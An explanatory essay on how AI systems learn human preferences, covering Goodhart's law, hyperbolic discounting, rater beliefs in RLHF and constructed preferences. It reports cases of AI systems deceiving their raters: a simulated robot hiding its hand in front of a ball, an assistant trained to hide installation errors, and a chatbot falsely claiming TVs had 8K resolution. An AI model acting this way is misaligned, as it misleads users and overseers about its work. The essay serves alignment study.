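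This is one form of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good guide once people or machines push hard to raise it. Wentworth illustrates it in *Why Agent Foundations?* with a story about a Soviet nail factory. When planners rewarded the factory for the number of nails, it made huge numbers of tiny, useless ones. The planners then rewarded total weight, and it made lumps of steel. Wentworth argues that a system can behave roughly well in conditions like those of its training, and that the serious trouble starts when something optimises hard. Bakshi and Bose's robots are a small example, as they did worse the harder they searched for high scores.

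In *Goodhart*, the last essay of a later series, Steiner rejects the common description of this as a gap between what the machine has learned and what the person truly wants. If several accounts of a person's wants fit equally well, there is no single true set of wants for the machine to miss. The accounts agree in ordinary life but differ in strange situations. "Wants fresh fruit" and "wants things that taste good" lead to the same breakfast in an orchard and different ones in a supermarket. A machine that searches for the world that scores highest on one account will probably find a world that is terrible on the others. Steiner doesn't think there is a paradise that only the correct account would identify. In such extreme worlds, the practice of describing people as wanting things stops working.

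Steiner therefore asks for machines that are cautious about moving the world far from what people know, and that learn how people want to be modelled. A smoker may want others to treat the craving as an enemy and the wish to quit as his own. Steiner calls such preferences about which account to use *meta-preferences*. Steiner accepts that the idea is circular, since the machine must already model people in some way to learn how they want to be modelled. Meta-preferences partly resolve the case of the doctor and the brother, because Smith can say whose account of him he prefers. They help less with self-deception, because the man with the piano would presumably choose the flattering account.

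Human supervision helps as long as the supervisors understand what they are seeing. Steiner recalls an experiment in which people trained a simulated robot to pick up a ball by judging videos of its attempts. The robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the ball, which looked to them like picking it up. Caution also has a limit. One reader pointed out to Steiner that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, especially if we want machines to invent new technology.

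Carlsmith accepts that slightly wrong values could lead to a worthless world if something optimised for them extremely hard over the long term, and concludes that nobody should build a machine to do that. The aim should be AI systems that follow instructions and refuse to deceive people, to resist shutdown or to seize power. Applying these refusals to their own actions would take much less knowledge of what everyone wants than optimising for it would. Carlsmith compares these systems to image classifiers, which make mistakes that no human would make but are still reliable enough to use. A robot of this kind that was asked for milk would fetch a carton and wait, rather than search through 100,000 plans for the one that would give the woman the most satisfying afternoon.

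Carlsmith still calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals in smarter-than-human machines with strange motives. *I'm bearish on personas for ASI safety*, from March 2026, doubts that the human-like character of today's models would survive the training needed to make them superintelligent. It argues that this training would have to push the character far beyond anything in human text, and that the result would not have the values people would have if they directed their own growth. A reader replied that people who made themselves much more intelligent would have no examples to follow either.

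Early in 2026, Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, told Transformer that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because the models weren't really superhuman. Models have become much stronger since. Leike and Garriga-Alonso are both reassured that progress comes in steps, which lets people correct mistakes in one model before building the next. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that methods for using weaker models to oversee stronger ones had worked better than expected, but he thinks "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human ability.

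One of the unsolved problems Steiner lists is which model the machine should plan with, and a better language model wouldn't settle this by itself. If the machine plans with the human account of the world, it can look up "milk" but will also inherit people's mistakes about how things work. Its best-predicting model would let it predict the results of its actions more accurately, but it would have to translate every result into human terms before it could tell whether the woman had got what she wanted.

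## What separating beliefs from desires adds

If a machine stores the woman's mistaken belief about the milk separately from its own beliefs, it doesn't have to share her mistake. If it also stores her desires separately from her beliefs, it can work out what she would do, such as go to the shop, if she knew what it knows.

### Learning from people who make mistakes

*Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2015) describes a program that infers people's preferences from their behavior, even when they may not know the facts, may be inconsistent over time, or both. In the main example, a man takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café but stops at a doughnut shop on the way and eats there. If he had wanted doughnuts all along, he could have gone to a branch of the same shop closer to where he started, and if he wanted the café, he should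 have kept walking. A program that assumes people are consistent can only treat his route as a slip.

Evans and colleagues explain it by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward loses value with delay according to this formula:

value now = reward / (1 + k × delay)

The number k sets how strongly the person discounts delay. With k at 1 and the delay in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 now, so the person would rather have $100 today. But $110 in 31 days is worth $3.44 now and $100 in 30 days is worth $3.23, so the person would rather wait the extra day. When the thirtieth day comes, they change their mind and take the $100.

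Suppose the café is worth 10 points to the man and a doughnut 4, k is 1, and delay is measured in minutes. The nearer doughnut shop is three minutes away. The café is six minutes away, and the route to it passes the other doughnut shop after four minutes. At the start, the café has a discounted value of 10/7, or 1.43, and the nearest doughnut 4/4, or 1, so he heads for the café. At the door of the second shop, a doughnut is worth the full 4, while the café, still two minutes away, has a discounted value of 10/3, or 3.33, so he goes in for a doughnut.

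Evans and colleagues call such a person "naive" because he doesn't foresee that he will give in. A "sophisticated" person with the same tastes foresees this and takes a longer route with no doughnuts on it. If that route takes seven minutes, the café is worth 10/8, or 1.25, at the start, which is still more than the nearest doughnut is worth.

The program uses Bayes' rule to weigh many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discounting and random slips. Including beliefs allows more explanations of the same behavior. Suppose a noodle shop on the longer route is closed. Someone who goes that way and eats at the café may have been avoiding doughnuts, or may have wanted noodles and not known that the shop was closed. A helper should tell the second person about the closure before they set out, but it can't know from the route alone which person it is watching.

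People explain these walks much as the program does. When 120 people knew that the walker had the facts right and usually preferred the café, they rated temptation the most plausible explanation of both routes. Another 71 people wrote their own explanations without this information. They favoured false beliefs and ordinary preferences over temptation, and their top three explanations for each route were the same as the program's.

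In the last experiment, 50 people saw someone eat doughnuts twice and go to the café once, by the longer route. Counting choices alone would suggest that this person prefers doughnuts. Evans and colleagues' program gave a 59 per cent probability that the person preferred the café, and 54 per cent of the participants also thought so. The margin of error was 7 percentage points, so the participants may have been evenly split, but they clearly weren't just counting choices. Evans and colleagues wanted later work to find a better standard than human judgement for testing such programs.

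A person's uncertainty can also make her desires easier to learn. *Uncertain Decisions Facilitate Better Preference Learning* (2021) shows this for simple yes-or-no decisions. The umbrella case illustrates why. Someone who knows for certain whether it will rain takes an umbrella on wet days and leaves it on dry ones, whether she hates getting wet or only slightly minds. Someone who relies on a forecast must weigh the risk of getting wet against the risk of carrying the umbrella for nothing. If she starts taking it when the chance of rain reaches one in three, then the benefit to her of having it in the rain must be twice the burden of carrying it when it's dry, because 1/3 × 2 = 2/3 × 1. The learner can work this out only if it has her estimate of the chance of rain, for example from a forecast that she trusts and it can also read.

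### What a rater believes happened

Developers often train AI systems by *reinforcement learning from human feedback*. People rate or compare examples of what a system did, a program infers a reward function from their answers, and further training makes the system score higher on it. But people can rate only what they believe the system did. When the simulated hand was merely in front of the ball, people praised it because they thought it had picked the ball up.

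Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, assume that a rater who sees o scores it by this sum:

score(o) = Σ B(s | o) × G(s)

Here s is something that may have happened, B(s | o) is how probable the rater thinks s is after seeing o, and G(s) is how much s is really worth to her.

One of their examples is an AI assistant that installs software while the rater sees only a log of messages. In a simplified version, a working installation is worth 10 points to her and a failed one −10. A failure normally produces an error message, but the assistant can hide it, which leaves the log as clean as after a success. When she sees a clean log, she is 90 per cent sure the installation worked, so she gives it 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 10 = 8 points.

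| What happened | What the rater sees | Her score | What it is worth to her |
|---|---|---|---|
| The installation worked | Clean log | 8 | 10 |
| It failed and the assistant hid the error | Clean log | 8 | −10 |
| It failed and the error appeared | Error message | −10 | −10 |

A learner that takes her scores at face value concludes that a hidden failure is as good as a success and 18 points better than a visible one. Training on those scores teaches the assistant to hide its errors. A learner that also knows her beliefs can work out what she wants. She scored the error message −10, so a failure is worth −10 to her. If a success is worth W, then 0.9 × W − 0.1 × 10 = 8, so W is 10.

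What looks best to a rater may not be what is best for her. Lang and colleagues prove that when this happens, and the same events always look the same to her, a system trained by taking her scores at face value will go wrong in at least one of two ways. It may lead her to overrate it more than she would overrate the best system ("deceptive inflation"), or it may give up something she wants in order to stop her underrating it ("overjustification"). An example of overjustification is an assistant that prints a long log she would rather not read, because she would otherwise suspect it of skipping the job. Lang and colleagues compare this to a student who spends a whole weekly meeting describing last week's work and leaves no time to plan next week's.

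Knowing the rater's beliefs isn't always enough to work out her goal. If she only ever sees clean logs, the learner has a single equation, 0.9 × W + 0.1 × F = 8, where F is the value of a failure. W = 10 and F = −10 solve it, but so do W = 7 and F = 17, which would make failures better than successes. Lang and colleagues ran four tests with simulated raters. A learner that ignored the rater's beliefs never found the best policy, while one that was given the correct beliefs found it in three. They attribute one of those three results to luck, because the ratings fit several goals. They also prove that when the ratings fit only one goal, a small enough error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred goal.

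### When modelling the rater works

No one could write down the probability a rater assigns to every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead assume that people think in terms of a limited number of features. For computer code, these might include whether it works and whether it has a security flaw. They model a rater's score by multiplying how strongly she believes each feature is present by how much she likes or dislikes it, then adding up the results.

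Suppose a person rates two pieces of code that both work and both have a security flaw. She misses the flaw in one and gives it 5 points, but notices it in the other and gives that −3. A learner that ignores her beliefs has two different scores for the same features and might average them to 1. A learner that accounts for what she noticed can infer that she values working code at 5 and a flaw at −8, so the code she liked is worth −3 to her. If she had missed both flaws, her ratings would have contained no information about how she values flaws, and a reward function that favoured flaws would have fitted the ratings just as well.

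Lang and Forré prove that the learner can recover the rater's values if every combination of features that can occur is a weighted sum of combinations she has believed she was seeing. In practice, she must notice each kind of problem at least some of the time. The learner must also know which features she cares about, which are present and which she thinks are present. Under these conditions, it needs very few ratings. In one of their examples, four are enough to work out how much a child likes or dislikes four features of stories, including scariness and moral lessons.

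Since nobody has such exact knowledge of a rater, Lang and Forré show that a looser model is enough if it can express every goal and every pattern of ratings that the true model can, and if only one goal then fits the ratings. They suggest building it from two versions of a large AI model. A capable version represents what really happened. The other stands in for the rater, and is either prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or taken from earlier in training, in which case it may miss the same things the rater does. The learner would use the ratings to work out how much each part of the stand-in's internal activity counts, then apply those weights to the capable version.

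Lang and Forré did not test this proposal, and they consider the stand-in its most speculative part. A prompt may change what a model writes about a flaw without changing whether it has detected the flaw internally. *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) describes a similar limit when the AI system itself has to estimate hidden facts, such as what its user believes. Those estimates improve the learned reward only if they are accurate enough and the ratings are informative enough.

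### Correcting the rater instead

Developers can also try to improve the rater's beliefs before she gives a rating. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes training chatbots to advise shoppers. When raters gave their ratings right after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while the real benefit to the shopper fell below zero. One chatbot told a customer who wanted an 8K television that two of the three models had 8K resolution, when none did. Liang and colleagues then simulated what would happen after the purchase and showed this to the rater before she gave her rating. Satisfaction and real benefit now rose together, and the chatbot said that no model had 8K. Language models played the shoppers and raters during training, but the new method also did better in a study with real users.

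Raters also have beliefs about how capable a system is. A car that drives perfectly can take a short road along a cliff where a clumsy car should take the long way round. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) showed one group a video of a self-driving car performing well and another group a video of it crashing, then asked both to choose between clips of faster and more cautious driving. People who had seen the crash tended to choose the more cautious driving. The effect was small, and neither group differed significantly from a third that had seen no video. Each group had 46 people, and the analysis used only the answers that people gave with extreme confidence.

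In simulations by Dandekar and colleagues, raters with accurate beliefs about a system usually trained it best. But when the system made a random move one time in ten, raters who thought it never moved randomly trained it to an average score of 3.11, compared with 1.47 for raters who knew it did.

People's choices between clips also depend on what they expect to happen afterwards. Someone watching clips of a chess program may prefer those in which it captures the queen, though they only want it to win. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, model the value of a clip as the reward earned during it plus the reward the person expects later. They prove that, under certain conditions, a learner using this model can recover the person's goals even if those expectations are wrong. One condition is that the person judges every clip using the same beliefs about how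 events unfold.

For example, a person might compare two clips of equal length that end in the same position. In one, the program captures the queen, and in the other, the queen is already gone at the start. The person expects the same future after both, so any preference between them must come from what happened during the clips. Someone who cares only about winning will have no preference, which shows that they want the capture only as a means to that end.

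### Desires that no one has acted on

The philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx argues in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* that a learner can use such links between means and ends to infer desires it has never seen anyone act on. De Font-Reaulx doesn't want a scorpion in the bedroom, but has never had occasion to show it. De Font-Reaulx is just as confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, a stranger, doesn't want one either, because scorpions threaten people's health and nearly everyone wants to be healthy. Data about other people can fill some gaps, as when Spotify suggests a band new to the listener, but no such data exist for things that have never happened to anyone.

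The paper proposes a formula for how much someone values an outcome o:

V(o) = r(o) + Σ Impact(o, x)

The term r(o) is how much they value o for its own sake. Each x is something else that o affects, and the impact is the difference they expect o to make:

Impact(o, x) = [P(x | o) × V(x) + P(not x | o) × V(not x)] − [P(x | not o) × V(x) + P(not x | not o) × V(not x)]

The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what o would cause. In the paper's example, Miriam is deciding whether to have a flu vaccination. Suppose having flu is worth −100 points to her and avoiding it 0, and she thinks the vaccine cuts her risk from 15 per cent to 5. The impact is then −5 − (−15) = 10. If she dislikes the injection by 2 points, being vaccinated is worth 8 to her, so she has the vaccination.

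A program that recorded only that Miriam values vaccination at 8 points might book her another one next week. A learner with the whole calculation can calculate that a second dose would have no benefit and that she would just lose 2 points from the needle. It can also predict that she would value an equally effective nasal spray at 10 points, even if she has never heard of one. If she started to believe that the vaccine doesn't work, the learner would predict that she would refuse it, without concluding that she no longer minds having flu.

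Reasoning from means to ends is harder. Miriam may have been vaccinated to protect her grandmother or because her employer insisted, and the proofs that behaviour doesn't determine desires apply here too. The formula also needs a value of r for everything that people want for its own sake. De Font-Reaulx's list of things people value includes freedom of speech, the survival of the tiger and a goal for Liverpool. We can infer little about how much someone values the tiger's survival from their desire to stay healthy.

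### Two people who smoke

De Font-Reaulx also describes someone who values smoking because she wrongly believes it does almost no harm, and who would not smoke otherwise. Suppose smoking gives her 5 points of pleasure, a serious illness would be worth −100 to her, and smoking raises her risk of that illness by 15 percentage points. Smoking is then actually worth 5 − 15 = −10 to her, but she values it at 5 because she thinks it doesn't raise her risk at all.

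A learner that stores her belief separately can calculate both numbers, but the calculation doesn't determine which one a helper should act on, and de Font-Reaulx doesn't settle the question. The obvious first step is to tell her about the risk, as a helper would tell the woman in the kitchen that there is no milk. But she may not believe the warning. Buying her cigarettes would then damage the health she wants to keep, while refusing would override what she wants now in favour of what she would want if she were better informed.

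Evans and colleagues also mention someone who smokes every day but wishes to quit and regrets each cigarette. Telling him about the risks of smoking wouldn't help if he already knows them. As with Smith and his chocolate, the learner needs a normative assumption to describe the smoker as someone who values quitting and gives in to temptation.

### Preferences that people make as they go

Both smokers already have desires that a learner could find, but *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that people often construct their preferences from their reasons and values when they have to choose. Suppose a woman is offered a better job in a distant city while her father is ill. She may have no preference until she starts to think about it, then lean towards the job after talking to a colleague and towards staying after talking to her brother. A program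 that asks her between those conversations will record a preference she is still forming. Dennett's customer did something similar on a small scale when he had to decide how many eggs to order from the menu.

A reward function would assign a number to each of her options. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object that this leaves out what the options mean to her, such as a betrayal of her father or a chance she has earned. A reward function also assumes that she can always rank her options, but she may have no common scale for loyalty and ambition. They propose that AI systems should learn what such concepts mean to people, and whether and how people weigh them against each other. They also want an assistant to follow standards that suit its role and that the people affected have negotiated and agreed on, rather than simply satisfy its user's preferences.

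This is a good argument against treating a list of desires as a complete account of what someone values. But a learner can't observe loyalty directly, so it has to rely on what she wants in particular cases, what she believes about them and the reasons she gives. Suppose she turns the job down. This is evidence of loyalty if she believed that her father would need her every day, but not if she believed that the company was about to fail. A learner that had ascribed neither belief to her couldn't tell whether her refusal was evidence of loyalty.

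Meeting a standard for assistants also requires ascribing beliefs and desires. People might agree that a good assistant is honest, does what it is asked and warns its user when she is about to waste her time. To meet that standard in the kitchen, the assistant still has to work out that the woman wants milk and wrongly thinks there is some in the fridge.
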